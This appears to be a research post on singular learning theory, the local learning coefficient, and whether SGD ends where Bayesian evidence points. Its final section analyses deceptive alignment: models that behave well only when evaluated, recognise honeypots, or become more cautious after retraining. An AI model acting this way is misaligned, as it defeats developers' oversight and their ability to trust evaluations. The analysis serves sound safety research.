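*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) argues that the clock and the pizza are versions of the same algorithm, which is based on the Chinese remainder theorem. By that theorem, if a number between 0 and 90 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder narrows the candidates to a set of equally spaced numbers, and only 10 is in both sets.

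A prime modulus has no such exact sets. McCracken and colleagues replace them with approximate ones, which contain the numbers near the peaks of a wave. They prove that a ReLU neuron driven by a wave of one frequency is active only on such a set. A network narrows down the answer by combining neurons with different frequencies, and the number of frequencies it needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. Their formula implies that, with four random frequencies and a modulus of 59, there is at least a 50% chance that the right answer beats every other answer by more than a tenth of the right answer's score. Eight frequencies are enough for a modulus of 5,900.

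They tested this on transformers and simpler networks with one to four layers. In the first layer, single waves described the neurons well in every design, and replacing the neurons with these waves generally left accuracy intact. Later layers of the transformers required a mixture of waves in *a*, *b* and *a* + *b*. The evidence for a common structure is good, but the description is very broad. Their theorem shows that it fits any first layer of ReLU neurons that respond to single waves, so it can't distinguish between different ways of combining those waves.

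McCracken and colleagues accept that the two circuits differ in detail, and compare them to two versions of a search procedure that visit the same items in the same order but store them differently. Whether the circuits count as one algorithm or two therefore depends on how much detail the definition of an algorithm includes, and so does the evidence. If the clock and the pizza count separately, each has its own local evidence. If they count as one algorithm, its evidence is the sum of the two, since their regions don't overlap. When the two evidences are equal, adding them raises the log evidence by only 0.7 nats, but broader groupings can make a larger difference. Modulo 59, there are 23,751 ways to choose four frequencies and 1,560,780 ways to choose seven. If every choice had the same evidence, grouping solutions by their number of frequencies would give seven frequencies 4.2 nats more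 log evidence than four.

### A rule and its exceptions

A network may also learn a rule and memorise answers at the same time. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) studies a task that requires both. Each input is a long list of random numbers with the label +1 or −1. Most labels follow a rule based on which side of a hidden plane the input lies on. The rest are random "facts", and the learner doesn't know which labels are which. The researchers test whether it can apply the rule to new inputs and recall the random labels from its training set.

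They analyse simple learners, including kernel regression, and find that a single predictor with enough spare capacity can both learn a rule and store facts. A stronger penalty on large weights can make it follow the rule more accurately but lose stored facts. On a version of the task built from CIFAR-10 photographs, deeper networks that learned their own features greatly reduced this trade-off. With any positive penalty, each of the simple learners has only one best setting of its weights. That setting contains both the rule and any stored facts, so they don't occupy separate regions whose evidences could be compared.

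Farné and colleagues don't calculate model evidence, but a rough calculation shows how little it may reveal about stored facts. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 training labels are random. About half of the random ones agree with the rule by chance, leaving 500 exceptions. One solution contains only the rule and models the exceptions as noise, giving the rule's answer a probability of 0.95 each time. Its total loss is about 1,985 nats. Another solution contains the rule and a list of the exceptions, so it makes no mistakes. If every possible list of 500 is equally probable in advance, specifying the right one takes about 1,981 nats.

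Only the second solution can recall the facts, but the two solutions' log evidence differs by only 4 nats. A network that stored the facts less compactly could easily have lower evidence than one that had learned only the rule.

### Skalse's polynomial

All these examples concern whether evidence can identify an algorithm. Joar Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, questions whether a low LLC even indicates a simple function. Skalse argues that the theory cannot explain why neural networks generalise from limited data, because it leaves out the map from parameters to functions. The post illustrates this with a polynomial that has 15 parameters:

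$$f(x) = \theta_1 + \theta_2\theta_3x + \theta_4\theta_5\theta_6x^2 + \theta_7\theta_8\theta_9\theta_{10}x^3 + \theta_{11}\theta_{12}\theta_{13}\theta_{14}\theta_{15}x^4.$$

If the only training example is $x = 1$, $y = 1$, then $f(x)=1$ and $f(x)=x^4$ both fit it, and the constant seems the better guess. According to Skalse, $x^4$ has the lower LLC, because its parameters can change in more directions without changing the function. A Bayesian learner could then meet all the theory's assumptions and still prefer complicated functions.

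The example doesn't work as Skalse describes it. With one training example at *x* = 1, the loss depends only on the sum of the five coefficients. Changing $\theta_1$ always changes that sum, so the loss curves upwards in exactly one direction at every perfect fit. Every function that fits therefore has an LLC of 1/2 and a multiplicity of 1.

If the data instead contain enough different inputs to determine all five coefficients, each coefficient contributes 1/2 to the LLC, so every function has an LLC of 5/2 when it is the true one. The multiplicities differ because several parameters in a product can be zero at once. A coefficient that is a product of *j* parameters adds *j* − 1 to the multiplicity at the point where all *j* are zero, and a nonzero coefficient adds nothing.

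| True function | LLC | Highest multiplicity |
|---|---|---|
| $1$ | 5/2 | 11 |
| $x$ | 5/2 | 10 |
| $x^2$ | 5/2 | 9 |
| $x^3$ | 5/2 | 8 |
| $x^4$ | 5/2 | 7 |

A higher multiplicity lowers the free energy, so the formula slightly favours functions of lower degree. At 10,000 examples, the free energy of the constant function $f(x)=1$ is about 8.9 nats lower than that of $x^4$, ignoring terms that don't grow with the data. A standard normal prior on each parameter also favours the constant function. A random draw from this prior is roughly 40 times as likely to have all five coefficients within 0.1 of those of $f(x)=1$ as within 0.1 of those of $x^4$.

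Skalse's general point still holds, because other models do behave as the post describes. For example, the model $f(x) = (1-s^3)x^2$, with one parameter *s*, gives $x^2$ when *s* = 0 and zero when *s* = 1. If $x^2$ is the true function, the loss near *s* = 0 rises as $s^6$, so the LLC is 1/6. If zero is the true function, the loss near *s* = 1 rises as $(s-1)^2$, so the LLC is 1/2. This model needs far more precision to represent zero than to represent $x^2$, although most people would call zero the simpler function.

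### Complexity relative to a model

In a reply to the post, Murfet was unsure which function in the polynomial example had the lower LLC, but agreed that some model would have the property Skalse wanted. Murfet answered that the LLC measures how hard it is to represent a distribution with a particular model's parameters, not a function's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program for it. Program length measures the information needed to specify a function from scratch, whereas the LLC measures the information needed to make an almost correct setting of the parameters slightly more accurate.

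Murfet also separated two questions about generalisation. Murfet thinks the theory comes close to explaining how a model with more parameters than data can generalise at all, but agreed that it doesn't yet explain why neural networks in particular generalise well on real data. Skalse replied that this was exactly the criticism, but accepted that the polynomial was "definitely pathological" and that low LLCs are almost certainly associated with simplicity in neural networks.

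There is reason to expect such a link because simple functions leave more room to change a network's parameters without changing its output. If a network needs only three of its four hidden neurons, the fourth can copy another neuron and take over any share of its contribution. In a ReLU network with one input, the graph of the output is made of straight segments. If two neighbouring segments line up, the joint between them can move along the line without changing the function. This room for change comes from how neural networks are built and doesn't follow from Watanabe's theorem.

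Skalse's own explanation is that functions with short descriptions occupy exponentially more of a network's parameter space, and that training behaves roughly like random sampling from the parameters that fit. The first claim concerns prior volume, which is part of the evidence. When there is no noise, the evidence for a function that fits the training data perfectly is the prior probability of the parameters that produce it. Skalse's objection therefore counts against using the LLC alone as a measure of simplicity, but not against comparing evidence.

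Troiani and Murfet (2026) have since connected the LLC to program length in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*. They use the Solomonoff distribution, which sums over all programs whose output begins with the data and gives shorter programs exponentially more weight. For any model that meets certain computability conditions, they construct a single program that draws parameters from the prior with increasing precision and generates data from them. The probability that this program produces a given dataset is within a factor of about 5.2 of the model's evidence. The negative log of the Solomonoff probability, which serves as a code length for the data, is therefore at most the free energy plus a constant. When Watanabe's formula holds for the whole model, this bound contains the term $\lambda\log n$.

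This is only an upper bound, and much shorter descriptions may exist. A model of fair coin tosses whose only unknown is the probability of heads has a learning coefficient of 1/2, so its complexity penalty grows with the number of tosses. Writing the value 1/2 directly into a program adds a fixed amount to its length, regardless of the number of tosses. The result connects the two kinds of complexity, but it doesn't make a low LLC equivalent to a short program.

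### Looking inside the total

A single LLC leaves out most of the information in the shape of the loss. *Programs as Singularities* recovers some of it for Turing machines, idealised computers that follow a table of instructions. The parameters are the probabilities that a simulator misreads particular entries in that table. For each kind of error *i* and input *x*, let $g_i(x)$ be the number of ways one such error can make the output wrong. Up to a constant factor, the average of $g_i(x)g_j(x)$ over the inputs gives the second derivatives of a polynomial that rises at the same rate as the loss.

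These averages can reveal how a program is organised. Suppose a machine sorts its inputs into two groups and handles each group with separate instructions. An error in one set of instructions can't affect the other group of inputs, so the average is zero for every pair of errors from different sets, and the matrix of second derivatives contains a block of zeros. Two machines could have the same LLC but differ in this pattern.

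The paper's main example is a machine that checks whether a string of As and Bs contains an A. Its instructions can have 30 kinds of error. When the machine runs for two steps on six short inputs, 24 of these never change the output if they occur alone. The polynomial curves upwards in only four independent directions.

A second machine does the same job but moves left when it finds an A, while the first stays put. When the only possible error is failing to switch to the accepting state on reading an A, both machines have an LLC of 1/2. Their differences don't affect the consequences of this error, so evidence based on it alone can't reliably separate them. The full second-order calculation covers only the first machine, so it doesn't show which machine a posterior over all 30 errors would favour.

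The paper also shows that the LLC can depend on error tolerance as well as program length. If a machine can correct any combination of up to *C* errors from a chosen set of *d* kinds, its LLC for those errors is at most $d/(2(C+1))$. For the 24 harmless errors above, the bound is 6 instead of the usual 12. Adding instructions that correct errors could therefore lower the LLC for some errors, even though it makes the program longer. But the added instructions also create new places where errors can occur, so the LLC for the whole program may not fall.

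Hitchcock and Hoogland also restrict the LLC to some of the parameters, in order to estimate it for single attention heads. Such estimates give a profile of the network instead of one number, and two solutions with the same total LLC can have different profiles. But the LLCs of the parts don't have to add up to the total. For the loss $(w_1+w_2)^2$, each weight has an LLC of 1/2 when it varies alone, and the two together also have an LLC of 1/2. For $w_1^2w_2^2$ at $w_1=w_2=0$, each weight alone has an LLC of 0, but together they have an LLC of 1/2. A low LLC for one head therefore doesn't show that the head contributes little to the network's total complexity.

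Even the full shape of the loss depends on how one represents the program. *Programs as Singularities* gives the example of a simulator that recognises part of a machine's code and looks up the result instead of running it. Errors inside the skipped calculation would have no visible effect on the loss, so we could not learn how that part of the program works from either the LLC or the second derivatives.

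## Does training end where the evidence points?

Suppose someone could calculate the local evidence of every solution in a network exactly. The ratios would give the odds for a random draw from the posterior, but nobody trains a network by drawing from the posterior. Training starts from one random setting of the weights, $w_0$, and follows the slope of the loss until someone stops it. The chance that it ends in a region *U* is

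$$P(\text{end in }U) = \int P(\text{end in }U \mid \text{start at }w_0)\,p(w_0)\,dw_0,$$

where $p(w_0)$ is the distribution of starting weights. The local evidence doesn't appear in this formula. Suppose two solutions fit the training data equally well and the first has nine times the evidence of the second. A posterior sample comes from the first 90 per cent of the time. But if 70 per cent of random starts lie on slopes that lead down to the second, gradient descent without noise ends in the second 70 per cent of the time.

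### Sample size and training time

The posterior depends on the number of examples, *n*, and not on training time, *t*, which counts gradient steps. In the modular addition experiments, *n* stays fixed throughout a run, so the posterior is the same at step 1,000 as at step 1,000,000. Grokking therefore can't be a change in the posterior. For this reason, Cullen and colleagues say they do not "identify sample size with training time".

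In the regression experiments, each training step uses new sequences, so the number of sequences *n* and the number of steps *t* rise together. But the posterior after *n* sequences doesn't depend on their order, whereas a network's weights depend on every earlier training step. Carroll and colleagues apply the formula for *n* to *t* by analogy, and attribute the resemblance to an "as-yet-unknown principle" of selection during training. In the comments on *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Murfet allowed for "some hand-waving in the connection between training steps and number of samples".

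The analogy has a basis in simple cases. Suppose the loss per example is $\tfrac12h(w-a)^2$, so that the best weight is *a*, and training starts from zero. After time *t*, gradient descent with very small steps has covered a fraction $1-e^{-ht}$ of the distance to *a*. With a normal prior of variance $1/\gamma$ centred on zero, the posterior mean after *n* examples has covered a fraction $nh/(nh+\gamma)$. If $t = n/\gamma$, the two fractions roughly agree. They are 10 and 9 per cent when *ht* is 0.1, and almost 100 and 91 per cent when it is 10. Both fractions grow faster when *h* is larger, so with several weights both methods first fit the directions in which the loss curves most steeply.

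But this loss has only one minimum. When there are several, more examples change the posterior odds between them however far apart they are, while more training steps only help if the weights can move from one minimum to another. Replacing the number of examples *n* with the number of steps *t* in the free energy formula is therefore a hypothesis about training that Watanabe's theorem doesn't prove.

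### When gradient steps sample a posterior

Training with the Langevin method used to estimate the LLC, but without the pull towards a chosen point, samples the posterior if given enough time. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) shows that the chance of finding such a sampler at a given minimum is proportional to the evidence for that minimum. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD), whose only noise comes from using a random batch of examples at each step, would behave the same way if its noise were equally strong in all directions and at all points.

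The training settings also determine which posterior the Langevin method samples. *A simple mean field model of feature learning* (2025) gives the prior variance as $T/\gamma$, where *T* is the temperature of the noise and $\gamma$ is the strength of the weight decay. Halving the weight decay therefore doubles the variance. For the two solutions considered earlier, whose squared norms differed by 2,000, this would cut the smaller-norm solution's advantage in log prior from 1,000 nats to 500. If someone calculates evidence under a prior chosen for convenience, the resulting ranking may not apply to the network that was trained.

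*A unified theory of feature learning in RNNs and DNNs* (2026) points out that batch noise is more structured than Langevin noise. With a squared-error loss, batch noise disappears at weights that fit every training example exactly, because each example's gradient is then zero. Apart from the effect of weight decay, the weights stop changing at the first perfect solution they reach, so training doesn't go on to explore others.

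Time is also an obstacle, because a noisy process typically takes exponentially longer to leave a minimum as the barrier around it gets higher. With 10,000 examples and a barrier of 0.01 nats per example, the total barrier is 100 nats, which at a temperature of 1 multiplies the waiting time by about $e^{100}$, or 3 × 10⁴³. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) concludes that Langevin training would need unrealistically long runs to sample the posterior of a real network, and that the claim that ordinary training does so is "likely false".

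Reducing the noise to zero doesn't avoid the problem, because the result can depend on when the noise is removed. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) distinguishes two orders of taking the limits. Running a noisy sampler forever and then reducing the noise to zero gives the posterior in that limit. Switching the noise off first and then running forever leaves the weights wherever gradient descent took them.

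### A posterior around one minimum

The best-known case for treating SGD as Bayesian concerns the region around a single minimum. In *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017) studied SGD with a constant step size. The weights approach a minimum and then bounce around it, and the paper examines when their distribution during this bouncing matches the posterior.

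They make four assumptions. The batch noise is Gaussian, its covariance *C* is the same throughout the region, the steps are small enough to treat as continuous motion, and the loss is a quadratic bowl that curves upwards in every direction. The bounces then follow a normal distribution. With *N* training examples, batches of size *S* and *D* weights, the step size that brings it closest to the posterior is

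$$\varepsilon^* = \frac{2S}{N}\cdot\frac{D}{\operatorname{tr}C},$$

where $\operatorname{tr}C$ is the total noise variance over all directions. The match is usually imperfect. Take two independent directions with noise variances of 1 and 9. At the best step size, the weights vary only a fifth as much as the posterior in the first direction and 1.8 times as much in the second. Giving each direction its own step size, in inverse proportion to its noise, would make the match exact. Experiments on linear and logistic regression supported the approximation.

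Cullen and colleagues cite this result to justify a Bayesian view of grokking, but it gives that view limited support. Mandt and colleagues assume the loss is bowl-shaped around a minimum, which excludes the flat directions that distinguish the LLC from a parameter count. They also say that the early search for a minimum, which determines where the network ends up, often violates their assumptions. So even if SGD reproduced the posterior around every minimum, it could still reach the minima in different proportions than the posterior gives them.

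In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) extend the argument to degenerate minima. They model the late stage of SGD as diffusion through a porous material, in which the degeneracies of the loss affect how easily the weights can spread. They find that, with reasonable training settings, SGD settles locally into a tempered posterior (one with the likelihood raised to a power), adjusted for which nearby weights SGD can reach. They report experimental support across several models and datasets. The argument no longer requires a quadratic bowl, but the agreement is still local.

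### Counting the functions that training finds

*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) takes a different approach, training a network many times and counting the results. In the main experiment, a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units learned to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones, using 10,000 training images. The paper treats the network's labels for another 100 images as the function it learned. There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, ways to label those images.

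They trained the network with SGD a million times from random starts, stopping each run at the first pass through the data with no training errors. For comparison, they drew a million samples from a Gaussian process that approximates the Bayesian posterior of a very wide network. The two methods had 913 functions in common, which accounted for 97.70 per cent of the SGD runs and 99.96 per cent of the Bayesian samples. A few tens of functions made up 90 per cent of each total. The two methods' probabilities for a function usually agreed to within a factor of ten. The average test error was 1.88 per cent for SGD and 1.61 per cent for the Gaussian process.

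Similar experiments with clothing photographs, film reviews and radar data, and with other networks and optimisers, gave strong correlations. Mingard and colleagues conclude that a network's design, through its prior over functions, explains most of its tendency to generalise, and that the optimiser makes smaller differences. They also found worse agreement for a theoretical version of gradient descent that assumes an infinitely wide network and infinitely small steps. The functions it found accounted for only 65.8 per cent of the SGD runs.

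This is good evidence that training follows prior volume on these tasks. A factor of ten is only 2.3 nats, much less than the differences of hundreds of nats in earlier examples. But a million samples can't measure probabilities much below one in a million, so the direct comparison covers a range of about 14 nats. Mingard and colleagues say they can only conjecture how SGD treats less probable functions. Their method also counts two algorithms as one function if both label the 100 images the same way. And they note that researchers who sampled the posterior of finite networks, instead of using a Gaussian process, found larger differences from SGD.

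Joar Skalse, a co-author, cites this line of work in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* to reject one objection to the theory, that networks don't learn by Bayesian updating. A commenter replied that the distinction matters more than many people realise, since networks capable of learning modular addition sometimes memorise instead. Skalse asked whether they do so more often than the posterior predicts. This is hard to settle by counting, because the count depends on when training stops. Under Mingard and colleagues' stopping rule, Power and colleagues' best-known run would have ended soon after the network fitted the training set and been counted as memorising. If training had continued long enough, the same run would have been counted as general, with no change in the posterior. Mingard and colleagues continued some image-classification runs for 64 further passes through the data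 and saw similar agreement, but those tasks had no comparable delay between fitting the training set and generalising.

### Pentagons and hexagons

Chen and colleagues compared the posterior with training in a network small enough to analyse exactly. The network compresses six inputs, only one of which is active at a time, into two numbers, then reconstructs the inputs from them. Each input has a pair of weights, and when the pairs are plotted as points in the plane, the solutions look like regular polygons. In the pentagon the network represents five inputs and ignores the sixth, while in the hexagon it represents all six.

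| Solution | LLC | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 7 | 0.06874 |
| Pentagon with a positive bias for the sixth input | 8.5 | 0.06180 |
| Hexagon | 8.5 | 0.04819 |

The hexagon fixes three more parameters than the pentagon, the sixth input's two weights and its bias, so its LLC is 1.5 higher. The free energy formula predicts that the posterior will move from the pentagon to the hexagon at about 600 examples. Chen and colleagues sampled the posterior at a range of sample sizes, with ten datasets at each size, and saw the change between 600 and 700 examples. This is a rare direct confirmation that the formula can predict a switch between two solutions of one network.

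They then trained networks by SGD on 1,000 examples, enough for the posterior to favour the hexagon. The loss fell in sudden drops separated by plateaus that matched the polygons. With each drop, the estimated LLC rose, as internal model selection would suggest. Yet they never saw a network move from the pentagon to the hexagon. Some went from the pentagon to the version with a positive bias, which has the same LLC as the hexagon but a higher loss, so the two leading terms of the free energy don't favour it over the hexagon at any sample size.

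Chen and colleagues say that there is "no *necessary* relation" between the two kinds of transition. Training may not move between the pentagon and hexagon if they are too far apart or the barrier between them is too high, though it might also make the move with a low probability at each step. The researchers instead propose the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis that whenever training moves from one solution to another, the posterior should make the same move at some sample size. Their analysis was inconclusive for two of the transitions they observed, and the others were consistent with the hypothesis. If the hypothesis is right, evidence can rule out some moves during training but can't establish that any particular move will happen.

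Falling loss and rising complexity are weaker support than they seem for the idea that training ends where the Bayesian evidence points. Deep linear networks also pass through a series of plateaus on the way to more complex solutions, because they learn the strongest patterns in the data fastest. A near-zero slope can slow gradient descent and cause a plateau even if the surrounding region has little posterior mass.

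### Why ridge regression sometimes stays

The discrepancy is larger in the regression experiments. The free energy formula implies that memorising should eventually replace ridge regression however many rules there are, but Carroll and colleagues' networks with 362 or more rules never switched. The researchers consider several explanations but reach no firm conclusion.

A rough calculation suggests that training was probably long enough for memorising to gain the higher evidence for a Bayesian learner. By the earlier estimate, memorising 512 rules gives a lead of about 12 nats per sequence, or 1.8 billion nats over the 154 million training sequences. For ridge regression to keep the higher evidence, specifying the memorising solution would have to take nearly 700 nats more than specifying ridge regression for each of the network's 2.65 million weights. That is like fixing every weight to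 about 300 extra decimal places. If the network could achieve only a twelfth of the lead, the figure would still be about 25 decimal places.

The timing also differs from the posterior's below the threshold. An LLC can't exceed half the number of weights, so based on the leading terms, even the largest possible difference between the two solutions would put the switch for 128 rules at about 1.5 million sequences. The network began to leave ridge regression after about 15 million. A gradient-trained network can evidently switch much later than the posterior does. It may need more training steps, but Carroll and colleagues note that near the threshold the turning point came well before the end of training.

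Alternatively, the network may lack the capacity to memorise so many rules accurately. The rules take up little room, since 512 of them contain only 4,096 numbers, but the network also has to compare each one with the examples in its input. Smaller networks had slightly lower thresholds, so capacity may play some part.

The network might also lose its ability to change. The threshold roughly coincides with the general fall in the LLC estimates late in training. Earlier work on smaller transformers of a similar design found many weights collapsing towards zero during such a fall, which could make it hard for the network to build anything new. Finally, training may follow a different selection rule from the Bayesian one.

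One could test the capacity explanation by taking a network that has memorised 128 rules and adding a few more at a time. If it was still memorising at 512 rules, with a lower loss than ridge regression, capacity would not be the obstacle. The same network design and data would then have two stable outcomes, and which one the network reached would depend on its training history.

### A model in which the forecast works

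*Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (Bai and Huang, November 2026) shows what is needed for evidence to predict the result of training. It simplifies the transformer to one layer of linear attention, whose prediction is a weighted sum of fixed quantities calculated from the input. For inputs of *D* numbers, this model has *D*(*D* + 1) trainable weights, and the training loss is quadratic in them.

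They trained it by the Langevin method with weight decay, on *P* regression problems that each had a different rule. The distribution of the weights then settles into a Bayesian posterior proportional to $e^{-\beta\mathcal L(w)}$, where $\mathcal L$ is the training loss including weight decay and $\beta$ is one over the temperature. Because $\mathcal L$ is quadratic, they could calculate the integral

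$$Z = \int e^{-\beta\mathcal L(w)}\,dw$$

exactly for any given training set. It equals the evidence apart from normalising factors, and its logarithm gives the average training loss after a long run:

$$\langle\mathcal L\rangle = -\frac{\partial\log Z}{\partial\beta}.$$

The mean and covariance of the same posterior give the test error. In simulations with 110 weights, the predictions closely matched the errors the network reached after 100,000 steps. The theory also predicted the long-run results of training without noise. With 10 training problems, the training error fell almost to zero while the test error rose, but with 100 problems both fell.

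These predictions work because weight decay gives the loss a single minimum, so every run ends in the same place whatever its starting weights. Bai and Huang also studied a version without weight decay, with $D^2$ weights. If *P* is smaller than $D^2$, the loss has $D^2-P$ flat directions. Langevin noise makes the weights drift along them without limit, so the distribution never settles. Without noise, the weights would keep their starting values in those directions. The agreement therefore confirms that Langevin training reaches its posterior when the loss has a single minimum, but it doesn't test whether training selects between separate solutions according to their evidence.

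### What a forecast needs to know about the optimiser

Forecasting a trained network's solution from evidence requires knowing that training runs long enough, and with enough noise, to move between the candidate solutions. It also requires knowing the shape and strength of the noise and the amount of weight decay, because these determine which distribution training approaches, and therefore which prior and temperature to use when calculating the evidence. If training can't move between the solutions, the outcome depends on the starting weights and on which solution forms first. Two experiments described earlier changed only how fast parts of a network learned, one through the learning rate and the other by rescaling a gradient, and both changed whether the network generalised.

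In small networks, researchers can check a forecast by repeating training from many starting points. If a solution appears in none of 1,000 runs, its probability under that training procedure is probably below 0.3 per cent, whatever its evidence. They can also start some networks in the solution with higher evidence and others in the solution with lower evidence. If both groups stay where they started, the evidence ratio doesn't predict which solution an ordinary run will reach.

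## Can evidence separate an honest model from a deceptive one?

Honest and deceptive networks are harder to tell apart than the two kinds of solution to modular addition, because a deceptive network behaves well whenever it expects someone to check. In the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger calls such a model deceptively aligned and argues that behaviour during training can't distinguish it from an aligned model. Which of the two we get therefore depends on training's inductive biases, its tendencies to reach some well-fitting solutions more often than others. Local evidence is one way to measure such a bias.

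### When the losses are equal

Let *H* be the region around an honest solution and *D* the region around a deceptive one, and suppose both give every training answer the same probability. The loss terms in their free energies then cancel exactly, along with any chance variation in the training sample. The log-odds for the deceptive solution are

$$\log\frac{p_D}{p_H} = (\lambda_H-\lambda_D)\log n - (m_H-m_D)\log\log n + \text{terms that don't grow with } n.$$

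The last part includes the prior term, which can reach a thousand nats when the two solutions' weights differ slightly in size. As the data grow, training errors don't reduce the evidence for a deceptive solution of this kind relative to the honest one, as they do for the shortcut that Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues describe.

Suppose the deceptive solution's LLC is 10 lower than the honest solution's. With a million training examples, the LLC term gives the deceptive solution a lead of 138 nats. With a billion, the lead is 207 nats, so the additional 999 million examples add only 69 nats. A difference of one in the multiplicities would change this increase by 0.4 nats.

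Suppose the two solutions disagree on twenty new observations, each 100 times as probable under the honest solution. Together these observations move the log-odds by 92 nats towards honesty. We would need 10,000 times as much of the original kind of data to move the log-odds that far, and it would move them towards deception. Cancelling the deceptive solution's lead takes 30 such observations if the original dataset has a million examples, and 45 if it has a billion.

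The observations could be new training examples, which change the posterior over weights, or outputs from one trained network, which change the odds that this network is honest. Hubinger describes a case where such observations are easy to get. An agent was trained on a game in which the gold coin was always at the right edge of the screen, and it learned to go right instead of to get the coin. Both rules fit every training level, but moving the coin shows within a few games which one the agent learned.

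### Why those observations may never come

Moving the coin works because the agent doesn't know it is being tested. In *Information-theoretic Distinctions Between Deception and Confusion*, Young (2025) imagines two AI gardeners whose owners both want native plants in a natural arrangement. One has misunderstood what its owner finds beautiful and plants imported tulips in hexagons. The other understands what its owner wants but would rather grow grass, which takes less effort, so it plants native flowers before each inspection and goes back to grass afterwards.

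Young defines a deceptive system as one whose behaviour, for a fixed goal, depends on whether anyone is evaluating it, while a confused system's does not. But a developer sees only the behaviour under evaluation, and Young points out that deceptive and confused systems can behave much the same there. An honest model and a perfect deceiver also look the same under evaluation. If each observed action has the same probability under both, its likelihood ratio is one, and more tests don't change the log-odds.

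Tests can help distinguish an honest model from a deceptive one that sometimes fails to recognise them. Suppose the deceptive model mistakes one test in 100 for real use and misbehaves on it, while an honest model would misbehave on only one test in 10,000. Each clean test then adds about 0.01 nats of evidence for honesty, so it takes about 9,200 clean tests to gain 92 nats. A single failure adds 4.6 nats of evidence for deception, which cancels about 460 clean tests. These figures assume that the tests are independent, but a model that recognises one test of a certain kind will probably recognise the others.

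Hubinger expects developers to catch some early deceptive models with honeypots, situations that seem to offer a safe chance to misbehave. As models get better at recognising honeypots, fewer will be caught this way. Retraining a caught model is also risky, because it can make the model either less deceptive or more careful, and Hubinger thinks becoming more careful is the smaller change. In the free energy formula, adding the caught examples to the training data raises the loss of the reckless deceptive solution. A more cautious deceptive solution fits the new examples as well as the honest one does, so the examples don't help distinguish the two. *Does SGD Produce Deceptive Alignment?* makes a similar point about adversarial training, in which developers look for inputs that expose a model's wrong goals. A deceptive model that understands the intended goal does well on those inputs too.

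### Which solution is simpler?

If an honest model and a deceptive one behave the same on the training data, the evidence can favour one only through their LLCs and the terms that don't grow with *n*. Hubinger thinks simplicity favours deception. The argument divides an advanced model into knowledge of the world, a way of planning and a goal. Any model needs the first two to do well on hard tasks, so Hubinger assumes they are the same in every candidate and compares only the goals.

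An internally aligned model has the intended goal written into its weights in full detail. A corrigibly aligned model has a pointer to whatever people want, and the pointer must pick out the right thing in every situation. A deceptive model can have any simple long-term goal, such as collecting gold coins. While running, it works out that good behaviour now will bring more coins later. Its weights therefore need no description of good behaviour beyond the knowledge all three models share. As the intended behaviour becomes more complicated, the aligned goals take longer to specify, but the deceptive goal does not.

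Part of this argument also applies to the LLC. Hubinger observes that once a model behaves well only as a means to some other goal, its performance no longer depends on what that goal is. Coins and stamps as goals lead to the same training loss. If changing the weights can shift the goal smoothly from one to the other, the weights can move in that direction without changing the loss, and such free directions lower the LLC. Suppose 20 directions are free in the deceptive solution, while the loss rises quadratically along them in the honest one. The deceptive solution's LLC is then lower by 10, as in the example above, if everything else is equal.

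Everything else may not be equal, because a deceptive network also needs weights that connect its goal to good behaviour, and small errors in those weights would raise the loss. Nobody has measured whether this connection constrains fewer directions than the honest goal it replaces.

Hubinger concedes that deception is slower, because the model has to reason from its own goal to the intended behaviour. A strong bias towards fast algorithms would therefore favour honesty. But Hubinger doubts that developers could use such a bias and still get good generalisation, since the smallest networks able to fit their training data tend to generalise worst. Model evidence also contains no penalty for running time. Within one network, extra steps of reasoning lower the evidence only if they require more of its weights to be set precisely.

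Sceptics reply that a model trained on a lot of human text already represents ideas such as following instructions, so an honest goal only has to point to one of them. We can put a rough limit on the honest solution's disadvantage. If the model represents a million possible goals and can point to each equally easily, needing one particular goal rather than accepting any of them adds a disadvantage of log 1,000,000, or 13.8 nats. Hubinger answers that accurate pointers are hard to learn. A duckling that follows the first thing it sees will usually follow its mother, but not if a person hatched it. The honest solution's disadvantage therefore depends on how closely one of the model's existing ideas matches the behaviour its developers want.

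Hubinger is unsure how large the gap is, and describes developers as some number of bits "underwater". Ten bits would be manageable, but 10,000 might require a fundamental change in how people train models. If we read these as log-odds, ten bits is 6.9 nats, which two observations, each with a likelihood ratio of 100 to 1, would overcome. Ten thousand bits is 6,931 nats, which would take about 1,500 such observations. A gap of that size would also correspond to an LLC difference of about 500 at a million examples.

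These figures matter only if training follows the evidence. Hubinger leans slightly towards that view and cites the experiments in which Mingard and colleagues counted the functions that training finds. Their direct comparison covered a range of about 14 nats (20 bits), which is enough to include a gap of 10 bits but far too small to include one of 10,000 bits.

### Arguments about the order of learning

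Hubinger gives a separate argument for expecting deception if the path of training matters. Early in training, a model picks up crude goals that only roughly match the intended one. Correcting them takes many small steps, each improving performance less than the last. Making a crude goal long-term takes fewer steps. If the model already understands how it is being trained, this change improves its behaviour immediately, because behaving well is now the best way to serve the goal.

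*Does SGD Produce Deceptive Alignment?* illustrates the race with an invented model whose knowledge, power and alignment grow along assumed curves. Deception becomes possible at step 125, long before the model has learned an accurate pointer to the intended goal, but different curves could reverse this result. The essay also lists ways the argument could fail. For instance, a model that cares only about its current task has no reason to pretend to be aligned for a later reward, although such a limited goal is, according to the essay, more complicated than one with no time limit.

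Sceptics expect the opposite order, in which training on text teaches a model what people want before it has any goals of its own. Later training can then make doing what people want its goal. They also doubt that gradient descent would produce long-term goals by accident, since each step improves performance only on the current batch of examples. Deception requires both a long-term goal and the knowledge that the model is in training, and a slightly longer-term goal doesn't improve performance until the model has that knowledge. Some sceptics put the probability of deceptive alignment below 1 per cent.

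Calculating the local evidence could not settle this dispute, because the local evidence doesn't depend on which parts of a network form first. The calculation is relevant to Hubinger's simplicity argument, which assumes that the training path makes little difference to the final model.

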